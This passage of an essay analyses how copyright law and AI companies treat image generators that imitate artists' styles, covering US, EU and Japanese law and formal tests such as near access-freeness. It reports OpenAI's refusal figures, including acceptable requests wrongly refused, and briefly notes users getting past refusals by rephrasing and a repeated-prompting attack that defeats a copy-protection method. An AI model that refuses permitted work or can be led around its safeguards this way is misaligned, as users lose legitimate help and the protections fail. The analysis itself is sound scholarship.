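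The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Trademark law aims to prevent confusion about where a product comes from, so it can sometimes protect a style that copyright does not. In *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha* (1992), a New York judge barred the sale of posters by the artist Patricia Govezensky because they resembled the "Women and Cafes" pictures of Itzchak Tarkay. The judge considered Tarkay's style distinctive in itself. The trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet calls the decision "absolutely terrible" in *Recent acquisitions* (2018).

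The US Supreme Court made trade dress claims harder in 2000, when it held that a product's design is protected only once the public associates it with a single source. This is the legal test closest to recognisability, but it depends on whether buyers recognise the source, so a program that can pick out an artist's work would be weak evidence. A painter suing over an imitation on a book cover would need something like a survey of book buyers, and would also have to show that the cover was likely to confuse them about who made it.

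EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, has sued Stability AI and others over about 104,000 pictures that it says were used to train Stable Diffusion. On 12 October 2026 the companies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that the claim about generated pictures tries to protect only a photographic "look", made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The judge hasn't yet ruled, and the hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

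Judge Kaplan's decision in the beer advertisement case partly supports EVOX, because he treated angle and lighting as part of what a photographer contributes to a picture. But he was comparing one photograph with another. A white background and a standard camera height repeated across 104,000 pictures look more like a method for photographing cars, and the Copyright Act doesn't protect methods. EVOX would have a stronger case if it could match a generated picture to one particular photograph.

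### The European Union

European copyright also protects expression rather than ideas, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has rejected a test very like "total concept and feel". It ruled in December 2025 on two furniture disputes. The Swedish designer Asplund had accused the retailer Mio of copying a dining table, and the Swiss manufacturer USM had accused Konektra of copying its modular system of metal tubes and panels.

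The Court held that a work is original if it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. An author's intentions matter only if they are visible in the work, so the processes that Wollheim cared about and the ideals in Hopkins and Riggle's theory would count only as far as the picture shows them. To decide whether a product infringes, a national judge has to ask whether it reproduces creative elements of the work in a recognisable way. A shared overall impression is not decisive.

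Suppose the book cover had two versions. The first has the painter's palette, light and mood, but every object in it is new. The second looks quite different as a whole, but the pair of hands in one corner comes from a particular canvas. A US jury that judged by overall feel might find that the first cover infringes and the second doesn't. A European judge following the December ruling should find that the first doesn't infringe, and that the second does if the hands show the painter's creative choices. The Court had already held in 2009 that copying eleven words of a newspaper article could infringe if they expressed the author's own creativity.

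The publisher might then rely on the exception for pastiche. European Union law allows people to use protected works for caricature, parody or pastiche. Around 1997 the music producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of rhythm from a Kraftwerk recording under a new song. After years of litigation, Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice, in case C-590/23, what pastiche means and whether Pelham's use could be one.

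In June 2025 Nicholas Emiliou, the Advocate General advising the Court on the case, proposed defining a pastiche as a work that evokes one or more existing works by adopting their distinctive "aesthetic language", is noticeably different from them, and is meant to be recognised as an imitation. His opinion doesn't bind the Court, but it is useful here because it makes open imitation of style the core of the pastiche exception.

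The exception matters only if the imitator has used protected elements, since nobody needs permission to imitate a style alone. The publisher would need it for the hands in the second version of the cover. That cover would probably meet Emiliou's first two conditions. The third is harder, because a publisher that wants the painter's look without paying for it may not intend readers to recognise the cover as an imitation. A generator has no such intention, so a judge would presumably have to consider the intention of the person who wrote the prompt or chose to publish the result.

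### Japan

Japan permits most copying for AI training under an unusually broad exception, which covers uses that aren't meant to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work. In March 2024, a subcommittee advising Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on how the exception and the rest of copyright law apply to AI. The guidance deals directly with an artist's manner (*sakufū*), though it isn't legally binding.

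The guidance treats a style as an idea. A generated picture infringes only if it shares creative expression with an existing work and also depends on that work. Dependence is usually easy to show if the generator was trained on the work, even if the user had never heard of the artist.

The subcommittee then considered generators fine-tuned on a small number of works by one artist. It observed that such works may share creative expression as well as a style. Someone who fine-tunes a generator in order to reproduce that shared expression intends people to enjoy it, so the exception doesn't apply. The artist can then refer to what a group of pictures has in common, which the judge in *Dean v. Cameron* didn't allow. This rule could well apply to the generators that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on one painter's works, depending on what the paintings shared.

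The Japanese guidance takes nearly the opposite position from the US Copyright Office on market harm. The exception doesn't apply where a use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, and artists had argued that large numbers of pictures in their style would cause such harm. The subcommittee accepted that these pictures might replace demand for an artist's work, but concluded that copyright law doesn't recognise this as harm if the pictures share only the artist's style. A Japanese illustrator who loses commissions to generated covers would therefore be better off basing a claim on how someone fine-tuned the generator than on the lost sales.

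## Rules for deciding when an imitation is too close

Copyright law gives painters no remedy for most imitations of style. A company that runs an image generator can still refuse to make them, and a legislature could restrict them more than the courts have. Either would need a rule for deciding when an imitation is too close. Companies and researchers have tried or proposed several, which rely on different evidence, from the words of a prompt to an artist's lost sales.

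### Refusing an artist's name

When OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, it acknowledged that prompts naming an artist could produce pictures resembling that artist's work. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it therefore added a refusal for users who ask for "an image in the style of a living artist". OpenAI described this as a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the generator.

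Users immediately began turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave himself a Ghibli-style profile picture. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it blocked artists' names but allowed studios' styles so that fans could make creative work. ChatGPT still refused some Ghibli requests, but PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* notes that users found workarounds.

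Hayao Miyazaki directed both films and was alive at the time. Taken literally, the rule bars requests that name him but allows those that name his studio, though both are for much the same picture.

A rule against prompts that name an artist needs no measure of style, only a list of names or a chat model that recognises them. It also uses evidence that a finished picture rarely provides, because typing a painter's name shows whom the user wants to imitate. But it misses users who get the same result without the name, either by describing features such as a muted palette and long, flat hands or by uploading a few of the painter's pictures. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded generator on the painter's works doesn't have to get past a company's filter.

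The rule also blocks requests that would have done no harm. For example, early generators could barely imitate many of the artists whom Moayeri and colleagues named in their prompts. The rule would even block a painter who wants to try variations on their own work, unless the company could check who was asking.

Stricter refusals can block acceptable requests as well as forbidden ones. OpenAI's testers wrote thousands of prompts to probe all its content policies, of which the one on artists is a small part. When the chat model could refuse requests, in addition to automatic filters, the share of tests that produced a forbidden picture fell from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent, but the share of acceptable requests refused rose from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. On prompts that reflected ordinary use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1 per cent.

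It is hard to tell how widely companies apply such rules in 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request, uploaded pictures and the finished image, but it doesn't mention artists' styles, so it doesn't settle whether the 2025 refusal still applies. Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2025), in *Copying style, Extracting value*, note that some AI companies have banned living artists' names as prompts. Frochte requested pictures by artist's name from four generators this year and got nearly all of them, but those artists had been dead for more than a century. Google's Gemini made pastiches of twelve contemporary artists after researchers uploaded the artists' works, so any rule Google has about names didn't prevent this.

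### A threshold for resemblance

A company could instead score every finished picture against an artist's works and block those that score above a set value. This would catch imitations however the user asked for them. The difficulty is that imitations of any particular artist are rare among all the pictures people make.

Suppose 10 pictures out of 1,000 imitate the painter. The test catches 90 per cent of imitations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

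| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitations | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other pictures | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The test classifies 900 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, but only 9 of the 108 it flags are imitations. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most 9 of the 990 pictures that are not imitations, or less than 1 per cent.

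The same test is much more reliable where imitations are common. If a court or a complaints desk received 1,000 disputed pictures and half were imitations, the test would correctly flag 450 pictures and wrongly flag 50. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag more than 10 per cent of the innocent pictures. People complain about pictures that look similar, so the innocent pictures they complain about are harder to tell from imitations than the innocent pictures on a website.

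False alarms would also fall mainly on human artists who work in the painter's tradition. Suppose 90 of the 990 other pictures are by such artists. If the test flags 54 of those and 45 of the remaining 900, it still flags 99 in all, but an artist in the tradition has a 60 per cent chance of a false alarm and everybody else has a 5 per cent chance. Real scores could easily behave like this, since the negative discrimination gaps that Frochte found were partly caused by a shared tradition, and a threshold that protected Levitan would flag many of Shishkin's paintings.

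A website that applied such a threshold to uploaded work would therefore mostly obstruct pupils and members of the same school, who may have learned from the same teachers as the painter and taken nothing from the painter. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two artists influenced the other. The website would protect whoever registered their works first against the rest.

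Anyone who wants to evade the test can keep generating pictures until one passes. If the test has a 90 per cent chance of catching each imitation, independently of the others, a user who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

Resemblance also does not prove copying. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, quote a US Supreme Court example in which two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems. Similar pictures can come from a shared teacher or subject. A threshold is easier to defend as a way to choose which pictures a person should look at. In the example of 1,000 pictures, a reviewer who examined only 108 would still see nine of the ten imitations, and could then ask how the maker had arrived at them.

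### Comparing with a generator that never saw the work

Vyas and colleagues proposed a rule based on how the picture was made. They compare the actual generator with a "safe" one whose training data didn't include a particular copyrighted work. If the actual generator is hardly more likely than the safe one to produce any given picture, that work can't have influenced its output much. They call this condition near access-freeness.

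For a prompt x, let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator produces picture y, and safe(y|x) the probability that the safe generator does. The rule sets a limit of k bits, which means that p(y|x) may never exceed 2ᵏ times safe(y|x). Adding up over all the pictures in any set E gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(E|x)

Suppose the safe generator would, by luck, produce a picture substantially similar to one particular canvas once in a billion attempts. The rule allows the actual generator to do so at most 2ᵏ times as often. With k = 10, that is about once in a million attempts, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With k = 30, the limit on the probability exceeds 1, so the rule guarantees nothing.

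Training a separate safe generator for every copyrighted work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues use two. They divide the training data into halves, with each work in only one half, and train a generator on each. For every possible picture they take the lower of the two probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each half contains a canvas that its generator has memorised and reproduces half the time:

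| Picture | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Lower value | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canvas A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Canvas B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All other pictures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined generator never reproduces either canvas. It makes each of the other pictures at most twice as often as either original generator did, so k is 1. This works only if no canvas has copies in both halves of the training data. Otherwise, both generators could memorise that canvas, and the lower of their two probabilities for it would stay high.

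### One canvas or all of them

Vyas and colleagues say that the work left out should be a single artwork, not an artist's whole output, because nobody can copyright a style. But the inequality holds for any set of pictures, so we can see what happens if the rule leaves out more than one work. Let E be all the pictures in a painter's style. Suppose the painter has made 200 canvases, and the prompt asks for a room in that style. The percentages in this example are invented.

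| What the safe generator never saw | How often it produces the painter's manner | The most the rule allows with k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One canvas | 40% | 80% |
| All 200 canvases | 1% | 2% |

A generator trained on 199 of the painter's 200 canvases can imitate the painter almost as well as one trained on all of them, so a rule based on leaving out one canvas hardly restricts imitation. A rule based on leaving out all 200 would restrict imitating the style, not just copying the canvases.

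This version would treat a shared tradition more fairly than a threshold does. If the painter's manner were common among colleagues, the safe generator would learn it from their works and might produce it 30 per cent of the time, so the rule would allow up to 60 per cent. The rule would restrict the generator only in what it couldn't have learned elsewhere, and wouldn't restrict human followers. The bound also covers every possible definition of the painter's manner at once, so a definition is needed only to estimate how often the safe generator produces that manner.

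Somebody would have to find all the painter's works in the training data, along with reproductions and other people's close copies. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by author, though their reason is that one author's works may share protected content. Putting all of each artist's work in one half of the data would also make the two generators less alike, which would probably raise k and weaken the guarantee. The editor couldn't run the comparison, because only the company that trained the generator has the data.

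### Too strict, too lenient, or both

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues object in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) that the law doesn't forbid a work from influencing a later one. Anyone may draw heavily on a work whose copyright has expired, on the ideas in a protected work, and sometimes on its protected expression, as the rap group 2 Live Crew did when it parodied Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A rule that limits all influence would block much of this. The objection is even stronger against the version that leaves out an artist's whole output, because the law permits an artist's style to influence later work.

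The rule can also be too lenient, because a generator may learn protected expression from other works that contain it. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from one photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A generator trained on the portraits could reproduce what is original in the photograph even if the photograph itself were left out of the training data.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that letting the safe generator see the work and learn only what the law allows, such as how to parody it, doesn't fix the problem unless every safe generator does the same. The actual generator has to stay close to all of them. If the safe generator for some unrelated painting has never seen the work, it will almost never produce the parody, so the actual generator must almost never produce it either.

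They would prefer programs that help judges measure originality, for example by finding how common an element is in earlier work. The more common it is, the more freely others may use it. TagMatch makes a crude start on this by searching for rare combinations of tags.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a generator can satisfy the rule and still reproduce its training data exactly. One reason is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. Cohen constructed a generator that stays within the limit by revealing only a few bits of its training data in each answer, but a user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct all of the data.

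The other reason concerns the method of taking the lower probability. Suppose a training procedure produces generators that store each work with a description of its ideas and return the work when a prompt matches that description. A user asks for a woman in a bare room lit by a low window, which describes canvas A without copying any of it. Generator 1 has stored canvas A and always returns it. Generator 2 hasn't, so it draws a new image, which will almost never be canvas A.

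| Picture | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Lower value | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canvas A | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 100% |
| All other pictures | 0% | 99.9999% | 0% | 0% |

Rescaling makes a one-in-a-million accident certain. The generator still satisfies the inequality, because k for this prompt is about 20, but a limit that large gives no useful protection. No real generator works like this one, and Cohen accepts that the method may be useful in many ordinary situations. There is also some experimental evidence of the weakness. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who repeatedly prompted a generator protected in a similar way and kept the picture closest to a target. This raised the chance of a copy from 0.40 to 13.64 per cent when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent when the prompts were specially written.

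### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's alternative takes the user into account and is modeled on a clean room, where engineers who have never seen a rival's product build a compatible one from a description of what it does. Cohen imagines a user working with a generator trained without a certain work or anything derived from it, and calls the user's chance of copying that work β. The training is acceptable if users with a small β also have a small chance, κ, of copying the work with the real generator.

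Cohen then proved that differentially private training meets this standard. Such training adds random noise so that including or removing any one work changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε. The proof requires that no copyrighted work's expression turns up in more than one item of the training data. If the data draws on N copyrighted works, the user's risk is at most about

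κ = e^ε × N × β

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a one-in-ten risk needs a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen's illustration gives one in a million, but the formula gives the smaller figure.) Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee is barely useful for 200,000 works. With 20,000 works and a β of one in a billion, the risk falls to about 0.3 per cent, which is why Cohen thinks the method suits fine-tuning better than training a generator from scratch.

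Differential privacy would do little for the painter, because it limits what a generator learns from any one work, and a generator learns a style from many. For 200 canvases together, the factor of e^ε becomes e^(200ε), which is too loose a limit to be useful. If the canvases repeat the same protected details, they may also fail the condition that expression appears only once.

Cohen agrees with Elkin-Koren and colleagues that a formula can't replace copyright law, but says nobody proposed that it should. In Cohen's view, the aim is a condition that is enough to prevent infringement, so it may be too strict but not too lenient. Cohen also proposes that when copying happens anyway, the company should pay if the copied work appears too often in its training data. Experts could check how often it appears without deciding what style is.

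### How much the original shortens the description

The limit k can also be understood in terms of description length. An ideal code describes a picture of probability p in −log₂ p bits, so a generator that makes a picture 1,024 times as probable shortens its description by 10 bits. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) had already proposed measuring copying by such a saving, which doesn't require knowing how a generator was trained.

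In their test, the person who complains writes the shortest program they can that produces the disputed work y, given the original work x. The accused person writes the shortest one that produces y without x. Both programs also get certain background material free of charge, including the parts of both works that copyright doesn't protect. The similarity of the works is the difference in cost:

similarity = cost(y given the background) − cost(y given the background and x)

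The complexity is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, which limits the advantage of a short program that tries every possible picture. The difference is 0 if x doesn't help produce y, and it equals the full complexity of producing y from the background if y is an exact copy of x.

Suppose a program needs 50,000 bits to produce the cover from the background, and a program that can also use one of the painter's canvases needs 44,500, because it can copy a pair of hands instead of describing them. The difference is 5,500 bits. If the cover shares only the canvas's palette, the difference might be 500 bits. Once both sides agree that the palette is unprotected, it goes into the background, where both programs can use it, and the difference is close to zero.

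Scheffler and colleagues apply this reasoning to a case about bee-shaped jewelled pins. One company's pin had 19 white jewels, and a competitor sold similar bees with 9 to 30. The court found no infringement, because the arrangement followed from the size of the jewels and the shape of a bee. Under their test, a short program can work out how to pack jewels onto a bee, so seeing the first pin would barely shorten the program.

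They report that their test agrees with the courts in all the cases they examine, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They argued in each case that the two programs would be about equally long, without writing them. In all six cases they work through, the courts also rejected the disputed claim, so the agreement doesn't show that the test would recognise an infringement.

There is no general way to calculate the shortest possible program, so the test uses the best programs the two sides can find. When both programs are very long, small differences get lost, and the plaintiff has to narrow the claim to the part that matters. Scheffler and colleagues leave the courts to decide how large a difference is too large.

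Elkin-Koren and colleagues say that the approach overlooks the distinction between ideas and expression. That is not quite fair, since ideas go into the background, but the test does depend on someone else deciding what counts as an idea. The painter and the publisher would have to agree on the background before anyone wrote a program. The cover's use of the empty room at dusk would count as copying only if the room were left out of the background. The test could also measure imitation of a style if x were all 200 canvases and the painter's manner were left out of the background, but the result would again depend on that choice.

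### Whether readers accept the imitation

The remaining kind of rule is based on whether an imitation harms the artist, usually by taking sales, and not on resemblance. An advantage is that it can cover harm even when the artist thinks the imitation is bad. Porquet and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of Stable Diffusion on 30 works by each of four illustrators. The illustrators thought it reproduced isolated features of their own work, such as colours and textures, but never the whole. They were more likely to approve of imitations of each other's work. Clients may be just as easy to satisfy, since they also see the work from outside.

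Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared human and AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing imitated each author in passages of up to 450 words, working from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the events in a real passage. The language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

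In a second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages that the writers were imitating. The texts these models produced shared little wording with the originals.

The readers were 28 of the expert writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 college graduates. They compared one human passage with one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which. Some chose the passage that better captured the author's style, with the author's real passage in view, and others chose the better-written one. The readers made 10,920 judgements in total.

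Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the effects look larger than they are. For style, the odds ratio of 8.16 means that experts preferred the fine-tuned model's passage to the human's 74 per cent of the time. (The odds for the model are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the odds for the human are the inverse, so their ratio is about 8.) The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompting alone are converted from the odds ratios.

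| Readers and question | Prompting alone | Fine-tuned on the author's books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| College graduates, style | 51% | 80% |
| College graduates, quality | 57% | 70% |

Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's style for 29 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had written made no clear difference. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, compared with about $25,000 for one of the expert writers, though the $81 doesn't include turning raw passages into a publishable book.

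The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they had trained on each author's complete works, while the writers received 20 passages. Each model also wrote only one passage, so the result for any single author depends on very little text. Even so, the experts' preference shifted so much that fine-tuning clearly made a difference, and the models tested are now old.

The experiment is less conclusive about harm. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that it undermines Judge Chhabria's expectation that established authors have little to fear from generated books. But readers compared the models only with other people imitating Atwood, so her own readers might still want her next book. The experiment bears more directly on the people a publisher might otherwise hire to write in someone else's style. Readers also didn't know which passages a machine had written, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say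 that telling them might change their choices.

They conclude that training a model on one author's works to imitate that author should not count as fair use. For general models, they suggest allowing copyrighted books in the training data if the developer prevents imitations of individual authors, except parodies. They acknowledge that users can get around refusals by rephrasing, and OpenAI's name rule has the same weakness.

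A rule based on harm would need evidence about sales or commissions. It would miss an imitation that cost the artist nothing, and it could flag a newcomer who took the artist's clients simply by being better or cheaper. Commissions might also fall because of generated pictures that imitate nobody in particular.

### Whether imitation without copying is a wrong

Loss of income alone doesn't show that anyone has wronged the artist, since every successful competitor causes it. The argument that imitation is wrong has to start from what a style means to the artist. Porquet and colleagues point out that illustrators spend years developing a recognisable style and that clients hire them for it. If clients can get that style without the illustrator, the illustrator has lost what they had to sell.

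Another consideration is how the imitator acquired the style. A Reddit user fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the illustrator Holly Mengert's work to reproduce her style, using her own pictures to make a tool that competes with her. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly distinguish people, who learn by reading, from AI systems, which have to copy the books first. This argument concerns copying in training, so it wouldn't cover a generator that reproduced the same style from a verbal description.

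The main counterargument is that artists have always learned by imitating one another. Elkin-Koren and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jessica Litman, who wrote that building on earlier work "is not parasitism; it is the essence of authorship". If painters could sue every imitator, they could sue their pupils and admirers, and might be sued by the painters they learned from. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this argument for human authors. If a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and then write romance novels, they compete with her without infringing her copyright.

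Commercial studios also imitated illustrators long before image generators existed. Porquet and colleagues describe how studios collect pictures from the internet, often without the makers' names, and have their own employees work in the same style for a fraction of a freelancer's fee. Anyone who thinks a generator wrongs the illustrator should probably say the same of those studios, as many illustrators would. That view isn't absurd, but it implies that the wrong can't lie in using a machine, although a machine makes it much cheaper to commit.

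The case that an imitation wrongs an artist seems strongest when someone uses a living artist's own works to avoid paying that artist. A rule based on this might protect the living in particular, since only they can lose commissions, and it would spare followers who develop a shared manner for their own purposes. Suppose the publisher thought the painter's price too high and had someone fine-tune a generator on pictures from the painter's website. The painter would have a real grievance, even if the cover resembled no single canvas and its hands were badly drawn. But if a designer who had never heard of the painter asked for a quiet room at dusk in muted colours and got the same cover, it is hard to say who wronged the painter, though the lost commission would be the same.
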